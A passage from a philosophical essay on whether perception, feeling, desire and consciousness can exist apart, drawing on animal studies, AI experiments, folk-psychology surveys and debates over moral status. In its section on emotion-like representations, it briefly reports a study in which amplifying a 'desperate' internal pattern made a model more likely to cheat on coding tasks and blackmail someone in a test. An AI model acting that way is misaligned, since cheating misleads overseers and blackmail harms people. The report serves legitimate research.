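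However, trade-offs do not require a complex nervous system. Gibbons and colleagues cite the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and will sometimes cross a copper barrier to reach an attractive smell. The worm could do this just by adding two opposing signals to get "go" or "stop". If a trade-off alone is good evidence of feeling, then there is good evidence that the worm feels something too. The bees' use of memory makes the case for feeling stronger in them, though it is hard to say by how much.

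Godfrey-Smith once suspected that bees have perceptual experience but no evaluative experience, and he takes the bumblebee results as evidence against this. He doesn't think the results are decisive, or that they apply to all insects. He still thinks an animal could be like this, but he takes the idea less seriously than he used to.

### Moods in animals with simple senses

Snails and slugs may have the opposite combination. Their senses are simple, and some have only tens of thousands of neurons. After an electric shock, a snail pulls away and learns what to avoid, but it also becomes more sensitive in general and reacts differently to things unrelated to the shock. Godfrey-Smith calls this a mood-like state and says fly larvae show it too.

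Researchers have also found something like moods in bees. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2011) shook honeybees, then offered them smells halfway between one that meant sugar and one that meant something bitter. The shaken bees were more likely to react as if the smells meant something bitter. In 2016, Cwyn Solvi and collaborators found that an unexpected drop of sugar had the opposite effect on bumblebees. These experiments test for a lasting positive or negative state that affects how an animal responds to things other than what caused it.

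A long-lasting state with wide effects is more like a human mood than a quick withdrawal is. But if someone turned up the sensitivity of every smoke alarm in a building after a fire, the building wouldn't be anxious. We don't know whether the snail is more like the building or the person who changed the settings. Even if it feels something, we don't know how little it consciously perceives, so it is at best a possible case of evaluation with *faint* perception.

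### Separate markers that pick out the same animals

Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, use different markers for sensory and affective consciousness. They count an animal as having sensory consciousness if its brain contains point-by-point maps of what several senses detect, and these maps converge. They count it as having affective consciousness if it can learn complex new behaviour from what helps and harms it. The same three groups meet both criteria, though the criteria could have picked out different animals. These groups are the vertebrates, the arthropods (such as insects, spiders and crabs) and the cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid).

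Feinberg and Mallatt think that both kinds of consciousness arose at about the same time, between 560 and 520 million years ago, because of the first predators. Prey needed to detect a hunter at a distance, and they needed something like fear to get them moving. On this view, most worms and slugs never developed either kind, so the snail would not feel its mood.

Feinberg and Mallatt say in *Subjectivity "Demystified"* (2019) that sensory and affective experience have different neural architectures. Sensory circuits map space, while affective circuits register good and bad. They think that in mammals sensory experience depends more on the cortex and affective experience more on deeper regions, and they point to children born with little or no cortex who show strong emotional behaviour. Other researchers think both depend on the cortex, and the children's behaviour might be partly reflex,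 like the faces such babies make at bitter tastes.

The three groups evolved their complex brains separately. If the markers work, each group also evolved both kinds of consciousness. That is decent evidence that the two tend to evolve together, but it doesn't show that either needs the other. Natural selection could favor having both even if they can exist separately, because an animal that saw predators in great detail but felt no fear of them would leave few descendants.

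Treating any of these markers as evidence of feeling also assumes that the animal feels the processing the marker detects. Feinberg and Mallatt reason that if an animal remembers a reward and later acts on the memory, it must have felt the reward. But a chess program can learn from its wins and losses, and few people think it enjoys winning. Feinberg and Mallatt can reply that they also require life and a list of other features of complex brains, but that would mean learning alone is not enough to show feeling.

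Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka use a single marker of consciousness, "unlimited associative learning", roughly an open-ended ability to learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions. According to *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch 2019), all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopods have this ability. But a single marker can't show that an animal has only some components of experience, because each animal passes or fails as a whole.

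In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose describing each species with a profile instead of asking whether one is more conscious than another. The profile has five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation, how unified experience is at one time, how integrated it is over time, and self-consciousness. Perceptual richness can differ between senses within a species. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than people do, but less detailed vision. An animal with low evaluative richness might respond only to large changes in its condition, while a person would also respond to small ones.

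Birch and colleagues allow the dimensions to be correlated, as long as they are distinct. But they assume that every conscious animal has some system of evaluation. Their framework therefore allows for an animal with detailed vision and rather crude feelings, but not for a natural Vulcan, whose score for evaluation would be zero. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies the framework to crows and their relatives, without arguing that they are conscious. It finds signs of some richness on all five dimensions, so it gives no example of an animal that lacks one.

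Chalmers also expects few animals to be conscious without affect, because he thinks affect is one of the oldest kinds of consciousness. It is controversial whether insects are conscious, but he finds it very plausible that they feel pain if they are. Sponges presumably can't feel pain, but they have no nervous system, so there is little reason to think they are conscious either.

Avoidance is old, but it is harder to show that *felt* aversion is. Bacteria swam away from toxins long before anything had a brain. If conscious vision appeared before conscious pain, the first animals with conscious vision would still have avoided harm, and their fossils would look the same as if they had felt pain. Chalmers's view is a reasonable guess from the animals we know, but the fossil record can't confirm it.

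If the components don't have to be conscious, it is easy to find organisms that have only some of them. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2019 study in which evening primroses made their nectar sweeter within three minutes of "hearing" a recording of a flying bee. He thinks plants pursue their own good but doubts they feel anything. So the flower perceives a sound but probably has no sensations. Whether it also has a preference depends on whether sweetening nectar counts as a choice.

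### Why an AI system might be conscious without affect

Engineers can build perception or affect without the other, even though evolution produced them together. Chalmers therefore thinks AI systems are the most likely real beings to be conscious without affect. Engineers have standard ways to give a machine something like perception and thought, and there are proposals about what would make its perception conscious, such as a global workspace, a mechanism that makes information available to the whole system. There is no comparable agreement about how to build affect. Some people would equate it with reward, the score that a learning system is trained to increase, but to many others affect in machines seems further off than perception.

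In 2023 Chalmers listed several obstacles to consciousness in the AI systems of the time, including their lack of senses, bodies and unified agency. Some of these obstacles look smaller now that many systems process images and carry out long tasks. He thinks a system with none of them might well have conscious perceptions and perhaps conscious thoughts, but that it would be much less clear whether it had any good or bad feelings.

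Godfrey-Smith is more sceptical about present-day hardware. A computer and a brain may do the same thing at a coarse level of description, such as answering a question, but very different things at a fine level. He thinks some of the fine detail in nervous systems probably matters to experience. More brain-like machines might reach the same grey area as very simple animals. He compares them with lumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, which have no senses and no body to control but can produce some of the large-scale rhythms of a living brain. Such tissue would have the rhythms without perception, the reverse of an AI system that perceives but lacks the rhythms.

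### Whether language models have preferences

Language models are AI systems trained first to continue text and then to act as assistants. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave them a version of the hermit crab experiment in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some rounds, the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain, and in others, a lower-scoring option came with a stated amount of pleasure.

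Four of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, made at least one trade-off like the crabs'. They mostly chose points when the stated pain or pleasure was mild, and mostly gave up points once it passed some level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was. Unlike the crabs, which received real shocks, the models only read descriptions of pain, and the study measured how these changed their choices. A person can respond sensibly to such a description without feeling any pain.

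Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences were coherent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should also prefer tea to milk. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked how well a single ranking could explain the answers. Larger models' answers were more coherent. However, the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, and a person who has to choose between two strangers' holidays will also give an answer, whether or not they care. The choices alone therefore don't show that the models cared which outcome happened.

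A system may state preferences that don't guide anything else it does. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, therefore compared what several Claude models said they liked to talk about with where they went in a virtual environment, including when some choices carried costs or rewards. The models' statements matched their behavior fairly well, though more closely in some models than in others. Their answers to a well-being questionnaire were less stable and changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the meaning. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

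On the motivational theory of desire, an AI model has desires if it has stable preferences that guide its actions. Schroeder's theory ties desire to a learning signal. Models typically stop learning from rewards when training ends, so on this theory a model may have desires during training but none when people talk to it. On Smithies's theory, a model has no desires unless it can feel pleasure or displeasure.

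A model would be an example of preference without feeling only if it had preferences and lacked feelings. These experiments are relevant to whether models have preferences, but none of them tested whether models lack feelings. Most people assume that models have no feelings, and they may be right.

### Emotion-like representations

Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models infer what a person in a described situation would feel. They found the relevant representations in particular parts of the models. When they altered a model's representation of how the person appraises the situation, its answer about the emotion usually changed as psychologists would expect. This is a form of perceiving emotion, or at least of reading about it, but it does not show that the models feel emotion, since a doctor can recognise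 a patient's panic without feeling it.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a model expresses emotion. They traced the components that give its writing an emotional tone, and by adjusting them could make it express a chosen emotion more than 99 percent of the time. This result measures control over how the text sounds. It doesn't show that the model feels the emotion, just as an actor's crying on cue doesn't show that the actor is sad.

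Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the closest match in an AI system to what an emotion does in a person. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model did something else changed which activities the model preferred. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" also made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to blackmail someone in a test scenario.

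In this model, a functional preference depends partly on something like a functional emotion. That is mild evidence against the idea that the components will be separate in machines, though the model may have learned the link from human writing, in which frightened characters generally want to get away. Unlike the snail's mood, the patterns in the model don't seem to last. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write, whether that emotion belongs to the assistant or to a character in a story.

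The researchers call these states "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any experience. A hedonic zombie would also have internal states that make it act desperate. And a language model has to represent desperation in some way to predict what a desperate person will write. This explains the patterns whether or not the model feels anything, so finding them doesn't count for or against feeling.

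### Tests for one component at a time

Many tests of animal perception pair a stimulus, such as one of two lights, with sugar, a shock or a puff of air in the eye. An animal that saw perfectly well but didn't evaluate anything as good or bad would do nothing to get the sugar, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell the lights apart. To detect perception without assuming evaluation, they need a test in which nothing good or bad happens to the animal.

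Birch and colleagues describe a test called trace conditioning that could be adapted. A tone plays, and about a second after it ends, a puff of air hits the eye. There is some evidence that people learn the connection only if they are conscious of the tone, the puff and the timing. Researchers could replace the puff with a harmless light, then leave the light out after many repetitions and check whether the animal's brain reacted to its absence. An animal that didn't care about the light could still pass. Researchers would first have to check in people that learning this version also depends on awareness.

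To test for evaluation, researchers need the reverse arrangement, in which the animal's condition improves without any new sight, sound or taste that could explain its behaviour. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a weak acid and later numbed the sore spot while they were in a particular chamber. They came to prefer that chamber, but uninjured octopuses, which had no sore spot to numb, did not prefer the chamber where they received the anaesthetic. The injured octopuses had to recognise the chamber, but the result is good evidence of valence even if they didn't see it consciously. To show *felt* valence, researchers would need a task that people can do only when they consciously feel good or bad, just as people may be able to learn the timing of a tone only when they consciously hear it. Nobody has established such a task for affect, and the experiments with hidden faces suggest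 that unfelt affect, if it exists, can influence behaviour considerably.

Researchers can separate functions much more cleanly in AI systems than in any animal. They could suppress all of a model's representations of good and bad feelings, then test whether its preferences stay coherent and still guide its behaviour when acting on them uses up something limited, such as steps. If so, the model has preferences that don't depend on functional affect. Researchers could also train a model on text that never mentions feelings. If the model still developed a lasting internal state that made it more cautious about everything after a setback, it couldn't have copied that state from people's descriptions of their moods.

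## Surveys of which mental states people treat as separable

The objection relies on what people find hard to conceive, which researchers can survey. There seems to be no large survey on whether a creature could want something without feeling anything. But psychologists have asked thousands of people what a dog, a beetle or a robot is capable of, and philosophers have asked people whether a robot can see red or feel pain.

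### Two dimensions or three

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, a robot and God. In each survey, people compared the characters two at a time on a single capacity, such as feeling pain.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that could explain the correlations among many ratings. They found two, which they called experience and agency. A capacity's "loading" measures how strongly it is associated with a dimension, up to a maximum of 1. Fear had a loading of 0.93 on experience, pain 0.89 and desire 0.76. Desire also had a loading of 0.64 on agency, the dimension associated with planning and memory, perhaps because Gray and colleagues described desire as "longing or hoping for things". They did not ask about seeing.

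People rated God high on agency and low on experience. They seem to have had little trouble imagining a being that plans and remembers but has little capacity for hunger, fear or pain. Such a being is a bit like a philosophical Vulcan, but the comparison is limited because "low" means low compared with the other characters they rated, and many believers would say that God loves people.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, asked each person to rate one character on 40 capacities, from 0 to 6, because someone who rates only one capacity never has to think about how it relates to the others. In their first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. The capacities fell into three groups, which they call body, heart and mind. Heart consists mainly of social emotions such as guilt and pride, while fear fell into the body group.

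| Capacity | Loading on body | Loading on heart | Loading on mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Experiencing pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Experiencing fear | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Having desires | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Seeing things | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.63 |

These three dimensions are uncorrelated, so we can estimate the correlation between two capacities by multiplying their loadings on each dimension and adding the results. For pain and seeing, that is (0.92 × 0.35) + (0.09 × −0.08) + (0.02 × 0.63), or about 0.33. The estimate is 0.79 for pain and fear, and 0.76 for fear and hunger. Fear, pain and hunger probably go together in these answers because people think animals have all three and robots have none. A defender of the objection would need more than the figure for pain and fear to show that people can't conceive of fear without something like pain,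 since the figure for fear and hunger is almost as high and hardly anyone thinks a creature has to be able to get hungry in order to be afraid.

The choice of characters also makes a big difference. In another study, Weisman and colleagues used 21 characters, ranging from a stapler to an adult human. The loadings from that study imply a correlation of 0.72 between pain and seeing, more than twice as high as before. A stapler has neither capacity and a dog has both, so adding them to the list raises the correlation, even though people presumably find the two capacities no harder to separate.

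Seeing still ended up in a different group from pain, fear and desire, and did so again when the researchers put their 40 capacities into Gray and colleagues' format and got two dimensions instead of three. Weisman later used the method at five field sites, which were chosen to cover a range of religious traditions, according to Inverse. People at all five sites distinguished bodily sensations from cognition, but emotions formed a separate group only at some.

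### What people infer from a single fact

The closest to a direct test is an earlier experiment by Weisman, Markman and Dweck (2015), reported in *Reasoning about sentience and animacy*. They told people a story in which a character looks into a box, reports one fact about whatever is inside, and wonders about another. For example, the character reports that the thing can hear them talking and wonders whether that means it can sometimes be in a bad mood. The facts and questions were about affect, perception, whether the thing could move or act on its own, and what it was made of.

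An answer of "really yes" scored 1.5, "maybe yes" scored 0.5, and the two kinds of "no" scored −0.5 and −1.5. When the question moved from one mental capacity to another, such as from hearing to moods, the average answer was 0.23 among 80 American adults, 0.20 among 80 adults in India, and 0.49 among 64 American children of about five. People who thought that nothing could hear without feeling should have answered "really yes". Most people apparently took hearing as a weak sign of feeling.

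An average below "maybe yes" is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can conceive of perception without affect. It is still compatible with a minority who answered "really yes" every time, and someone might think that anything that hears must feel *something* but doubt that it has moods.

In *Emotions as the product of body and mind* (2021), Weisman, Dweck and Markman reanalysed ratings from 1,758 adults to see whether any dependence among body, heart and mind runs one way. Depending on the sample, only 4 to 11 percent of ratings put a character's heart higher than its body, and only 1 to 4 percent put its heart higher than its mind. Differences between body and mind ran in both directions, with 31 to 68 percent of ratings putting mind higher and 23 to 46 percent putting body higher.

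People rarely credit a creature with guilt or love unless they also credit it with bodily feelings and thought. This resembles Brentano's one-way separability, but it may only reflect a belief that guilt and love are more demanding capacities. People could expect a creature with those capacities to have the simpler ones too, without thinking that guilt and love depend on them. By contrast, people can rate a creature either higher or lower on pain, fear and hunger than on seeing and remembering. This is only a partial double dissociation in their judgments, because someone who rates a beetle 5 for pain and 3 for sight may still think it can see.

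Some people treat desire and perception as separable when they think about the afterlife. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2021) asked people in six populations which capacities continue after death. People were more likely to say that desires and knowledge continue than that perception or bodily states do. For example, a dead grandfather who still wants his family to get along, but can't see or hear them, would have a desire without current perception. However, most answers in every population didn't fit this pattern. The grandfather also had a lifetime of seeing and hearing, so he isn't an example of a creature with desires that never perceived anything.

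### The robot that sees red

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, asked philosophers and non-philosophers about a simple robot. In one story, it has to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door, which it does. In the other, the red box gives it an electric shock, and it doesn't try to move the box again. The questions were whether the robot saw red and whether it felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Other versions of the stories had a human in place of the robot. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, gives the average answers:

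| | Human saw red | Human felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |

Non-philosophers were fairly willing to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain. The robot stayed away from the box after it was shocked, so they also seem to have separated avoidance from pain. Philosophers tended to deny both seeing red and feeling pain, but were less sure about red.

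A large replication project repeated the study as one of 40, and non-philosophers were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the study across cultures and also asked whether the robot "experienced" red or pain. People were likely to say that it experienced red but reluctant to say that it experienced pain.

Sytsma and Machery first explained this by valence. They proposed that people deny only that robots have states that feel good or bad, such as pain, and not neutral states, such as seeing red. If that is right, ordinary people already make the distinction that Chalmers needs to describe a Vulcan.

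Sytsma has since given up this explanation. He now thinks that people regard colours as properties of objects and pains as properties of bodies. On this account, people say the robot sees red because they think the red is on the box, and deny that it feels pain because they think there is no pain in its metal arm. Their answers therefore provide very little evidence about affect.

A foul smell would help decide between the two explanations, since it is unpleasant but comes from an outside object. People should deny that the robot smells it if the valence explanation is right, and readily say that it does if Sytsma's is. Other researchers have asked people whether a simple robot could smell things and feel emotions, and found that valence made no difference to the answers, which counts against the valence explanation, at least for smells.

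Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspect that people say the robot "saw" red only because the survey gives them no other way to say that it detected red. They let people choose from a list of statements that included "detected" and "located", and only 28 percent chose "saw" for the robot. But only 57 percent chose "saw" for a human student who did the same task, and only 50 percent agreed that the student had detected the colour. Something was therefore wrong with the list. Sytsma repeated the study four times in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. With a new sample of non-philosophers, 42 percent chose "saw" for the robot. The figure passed 50 percent when all the statements had the same grammatical form, and stayed above 50 percent when "saw" came first and when "detected" was removed.

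This shows that people will say the robot "saw" red, but not what they mean by it. Wyrwa argues that these studies never established a good way to measure whether people are thinking of phenomenal consciousness. Someone may say that the robot saw red because it sorted the boxes correctly, while supposing that it has no more sensation of redness than a supermarket scanner. Asking whether the robot "experienced" red helps a little, but "experience" can also just mean "undergo", as when a bridge experiences heavy traffic. If people mean only that the robot takes in information, they have separated perception from pain, which almost everyone accepts is possible. They would have separated *sensation* from pain only if they meant that redness had a felt quality for the robot.

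### Pain that nobody feels

Reuter and Sytsma reported in 2020 that the non-philosophers they surveyed tended to think unfelt pains are possible and even common, whereas philosophers often treat "unfelt pain" as a contradiction. *Where Is Your Pain?*, a comparison of Americans and South Koreans by Kim, Poth and colleagues, cites mounting evidence that English speakers treat pains as states of the body and not of the mind. If a pain is in the knee, it can presumably remain there while the person is too distracted to feel it.

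This removes one supposed impossibility but doesn't help much with the others. People who accept unfelt pain may be using "pain" to mean the damage, or whatever in the knee would normally hurt. If so, they are separating an injury from the sensation of it, as the stove case already does. There seems to be no comparable survey about pain that someone feels but doesn't mind, although one would be easy to run using a report of pain asymbolia.

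### How much philosophers disagree

Philosophers, who have years of training in thinking about strange cases, also disagree about what is conceivable. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 philosophers and asked about zombies, which are usually defined as exact physical duplicates of people that have no consciousness. About 16 percent leaned towards saying that zombies are inconceivable, 37 percent that they are conceivable but not possible, and 24 percent that they are possible. The rest gave other answers or had no view.

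The question about zombies is useful here only as a comparison. Unlike a zombie, a Vulcan is conscious and need not be a physical duplicate of anyone, so a philosopher could reject zombies and accept Vulcans. But if one in six specialists can't conceive of something that most of the others can, then one person's inability to conceive of it is weak evidence that nobody can.

### A survey that would test the objection

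In nearly all these surveys, people judged what a familiar kind of thing is actually like. Someone who says that a robot sees but feels no fear judges that it has one without the other. They may not have a coherent creature in mind, and even a creature that can be coherently imagined might be impossible. Someone who thinks that beetles have both pain and desires can still accept that something else could have only one of them.

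A better survey would describe creatures that each have one component and lack another. One animal always chooses warm places and will push open a heavy door to reach one, but it has never felt anything. Another is afraid of hawks and hides from them, but its fear isn't unpleasant. A third finds its fear unpleasant but has no inclination to hide. The last two descriptions separate felt aversion from motivational aversion. For each creature, people would say how hard it is to imagine, whether it could exist, and whether the description contradicts itself.

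The survey also needs comparison items, such as the thousand-sided figure, which is possible, and the self-contradictory village barber. People who say the barber could exist will probably accept almost anything, so their acceptance of the warmth-loving animal wouldn't mean much. If people rate that animal as hard to imagine but possible, like the thousand-sided figure, the objection rests on confusing difficulty with impossibility. If they call the animal contradictory about as often as they call a married bachelor contradictory, the objection is at least right about the ordinary concept of preference.

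Researchers would also need to check what people had imagined. They could add that the door is stuck and ask how the animal feels about it. Someone who answers "frustrated" has imagined a different animal from the one described. It would be better to remind these people of the description, ask again, and report their answers separately than to drop them from the results. Some of them may have been unable to leave the feeling out, and the objection is about those people.

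Another survey worth running would compare people who have felt pain on morphine without minding it, or who have experienced depersonalisation, with people who have had neither experience. If the first group finds the idea of a pain that isn't unpleasant much easier to accept, other people's difficulty with it may come from what they have felt so far.

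## How far separability matters for a criterion of moral status

Suppose biologists discover a new kind of animal and give it a probability of 0.5 of having each of desire, sensation, perception and emotion. If the four always occur together, the probability that the animal has all four is 0.5, and so is the probability that it has at least one. Someone who thinks moral status requires all four would then have as much reason to protect it as someone who thinks any one is enough.

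If an animal has each of the four capacities with probability 0.5, and the four are independent, it has all of them with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Someone who thinks moral status requires all four can then largely disregard the animal, while someone who thinks any one is enough should be nearly certain that it matters morally.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the components are independent in this animal with probability *s*, and otherwise are either all present or all absent. The two people's probabilities then differ by 0.875 × *s*. If *s* is 0.2, their probabilities are about 0.41 and 0.59, and they will probably treat the animal in much the same way. The choice of criterion therefore matters in practice only to the extent that the components are likely to be independent.

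One-way dependence between the components doesn't make the criteria for moral status agree. Suppose emotion needs desire, desire needs sensation and sensation needs perception, but not the reverse. If the probability that an animal has each is 0.3 for emotion, 0.5 for desire, 0.6 for sensation and 0.9 for perception, then it has all four with probability 0.3 and at least one with probability 0.9. So the more modest objection, that some components need others, leaves most of the moral dispute unresolved.

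Chalmers expects his dispute with affective sentientists to matter more for AI systems than for animals, because he thinks AI systems are more likely to be conscious without affect. If people accept affective sentientism, he says, they will treat such systems as tools, and may deliberately build them without affect to avoid harming anyone. If consciousness is enough for moral status, they would be creating beings with moral status and treating them as tools.

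### Why creatures nobody will meet can still matter

Two criteria can pick out the same creatures even if only one of them explains why those creatures matter. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, as philosophers like to say, then "has a heart" and "has kidneys" pick out the same animals, but only the heart pumps blood. We can see this difference by asking what would happen to an animal that had one organ but not the other, even if no such animal exists.

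Why a creature matters also affects how we should treat it. If cows matter only because they can feel good or bad, a farmer who gives them pleasant lives and kills them painlessly has at least avoided the worst wrongs. If they also matter because they want to go on doing things, killing them painlessly needs more justification.

Imagined creatures can't help us test a criterion of moral status if their descriptions are contradictory. If the description of a Vulcan is contradictory, asking whether it would be wrong to kill one is like asking whether it would be wrong to kill a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. But if Vulcans are merely biologically impossible, our judgments about them could still show what we think matters in ourselves.

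### Trolleys, zombies and Vulcans

Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five unconscious zombies. He would save the human, and he is even surer of this when there is only one zombie. But he doesn't know what to say about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and in practice he would kill the chicken.

Moral uncertainty is one reason to give zombies some moral weight. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, then eight billion zombies matter, in expectation, as much as eight million chickens. Chalmers also takes seriously the view that a forest matters slightly for its own sake. If a forest can matter without being conscious, presumably zombies can too.

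He has no such hesitation about Vulcans. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, and he accepts that a human's prospect of a joyful life might decide a choice between one human and one Vulcan in the human's favor. But he thinks a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's, and in the same way, and if he is right, affective sentientism is false.

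Chalmers also has an argument that doesn't rely only on this intuition. He imagines people who feel only the faintest joy and suffering. If they matter about as much as the rest of us, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling should make them not matter at all. If they matter only a fraction as much, it seems that real people with a fairly narrow emotional range also matter less than more excitable people, which he finds monstrous.

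The argument works well against anyone who measures how much a person matters by how intensely they feel, but less well against someone who thinks any capacity for feeling brings full moral status, because every criterion with a cut-off has the same difficulty. For example, a creature whose only experience is a very faint glow for one second a day differs from an unconscious creature about as little as the faint feelers differ from Vulcans. Chalmers could reply that the step from no experience to some experience is never small, since there is now someone there. But an affective sentientist could say the same about the step from caring about nothing to caring very slightly about one thing.

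### Whether a Vulcan matters for its own sake

Smithies shares the intuition about Vulcans but doesn't think it is evidence that they have moral status. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a commute. Neither has moral status on his view, but both matter because of what they do for people. He calls this derived moral significance, which would also explain why Chalmers hesitates to sacrifice a planet of zombies for a chicken.

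Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would still be just about as bad if we stipulate that her death affects nobody else who matters. Mogensen (2025) replies similarly in *Once More, Without Feeling* that it is wrong to kill Vulcans to provide treats for hamsters, even if no sentient being values Vulcans.

This seems to me a good answer as far as derived significance goes, since burning a painting is much easier to justify if nobody will ever see it. It doesn't address Smithies's other suspicion, that people who sympathise with Vulcans are thinking of the humans whom Vulcans resemble. It is hard to imagine the Vulcan physicist feeling no dismay at all, and even slight dismay would be enough for moral status on Smithies's view too.

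Smithies uses the Blob, his indifferent alien on the ocean floor, to get away from this resemblance. He asks what could make its life better or worse. We can't benefit it by moving red things closer, since it doesn't care whether it sees them. He thinks we can't harm it by killing it either, because it is equally indifferent to dying. On his view, we can damage or destroy the Blob, as we can a plant or a machine, but we can't wrong it.

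Philosophers have also imagined simpler creatures. Andrew Lee's creature experiences only a slight brightness. Mogensen imagines a filter feeder, fixed to the sea floor, that hears one low, muffled, unchanging tone and has no other mental life. He isn't sure this animal matters morally any more than the unconscious organism growing next to it.

Chalmers is much less confident about blobs than about Vulcans. He is somewhat inclined to say that a creature that experiences only brightness has partial moral status, perhaps because any experience brings some meaningful contact with the world. If he had to deny it moral status, he would say that moral status requires affective, cognitive or agentive consciousness, meaning conscious feeling, thinking or acting. Smithies's Blob would still qualify, because it thinks "that is red". Smithies finds that unbelievable, but Chalmers suspects that a creature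 that can consciously think may even have full moral status.

### Smithies's explanatory argument

Smithies doesn't want his case to depend on blobs. He and Chalmers are both attracted to the view that zombies lack moral status, and Smithies asks what could explain why they lack it. Both assume, for this argument, that a being has moral status if and only if it is a "welfare subject", meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

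Chalmers suggested in *Reality+* that consciousness is valuable and that everything else of value depends on it. Smithies thinks this conflates being valuable in itself with being good *for* someone. He borrows G. E. Moore's example of two worlds that no one will ever see, one beautiful and the other just a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, but not better for anyone. Smithies accepts that consciousness may be valuable in itself, but he denies that merely being conscious is good for the creature.

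Smithies gives two further reasons against the view that consciousness itself is good for its owner. If it were, it could outweigh a mild enough pain, so a creature that experienced only one slightly unpleasant ache would be better off than if it felt nothing, which seems wrong. He also imagines that an accident will leave him permanently comatose, and finds that he has no preference between experiencing nothing and having a monotonous tune in his head for the rest of his life. Many people would refuse an operation that removed all their experience and left their behaviour unchanged, but Smithies thinks they would want to keep the taste of wine and the pleasure of thinking, not consciousness as such.

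Even if someone preferred the tune, that would not refute him, because a person who has valued awareness for decades might want to keep some of it and so have something to lose, whereas a blob never wanted it.

Experience alone can't explain what makes a being a welfare subject, according to Smithies. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, and most philosophers think a person with real friends is better off than someone with the same experiences in the machine. But if friendship and achievement are good for people apart from the experiences they bring, we need to explain why an unconscious zombie couldn't benefit from them.

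Smithies's answer starts from the "resonance constraint", an idea he takes from Peter Railton (1986). Railton said that what is good for a person must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. It would be strange to tell someone that stamp collecting was the great good of their life if no amount of information or reflection could make them care about it. Smithies turns this into an argument with two premises:

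1. A being is a welfare subject only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure in what they are about.

It follows that a being that can't feel pleasure isn't a welfare subject. This excludes zombies, blobs and Vulcans for the same reason, so if the premises are true, Smithies has the explanation he was looking for.

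The first premise is enough to exclude a blob that cares about nothing. Excluding a physicist who thinks her research is important requires the second premise, which rests on the disputed case of Radioman and on the regress argument against judgments of value. Chalmers strongly rejects that premise. He is also inclined to reject the resonance constraint, since he thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it. Even if the constraint is true, he says, a sufficiently rational blob might find its experience attractive. That seems too generous, because a blob that could reflect on brightness and come to like it would be very different from one that cares about nothing.

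Chalmers offers his own explanation, which he calls speculative. Knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires may be valuable for more than the experiences that come with them, but only a conscious being can find them meaningful. On this account, consciousness is a precondition for benefiting from these things, so zombies gain nothing from friendship, while Vulcans can gain from knowledge. However, Smithies would say that "meaningful" needs explaining. He doubts that anything means much to a Vulcan if nothing can please or trouble her.

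Smithies also thinks anyone who says Vulcans matter must accept an unwelcome result. If Vulcans matter because they have motives, then zombies matter too. If they matter because they consciously judge things to be good, then conscious beings that can't make such judgments are left out. If they matter just because they are conscious, then blobs matter too. This is a problem for the view that all and only conscious beings matter. Chalmers is prepared to give up "all" if blobs turn out not to matter, which would avoid much of the problem.

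### A middle position, and the return of the zombies

Luke Roelofs's motivational sentientism requires consciousness that presents its subject with reasons to act. It would deny moral status to blobs but could grant it to Vulcans. According to Smithies, Roelofs is officially neutral about which kinds of consciousness can present such reasons, so Vulcans have moral status if their judgments can do so.

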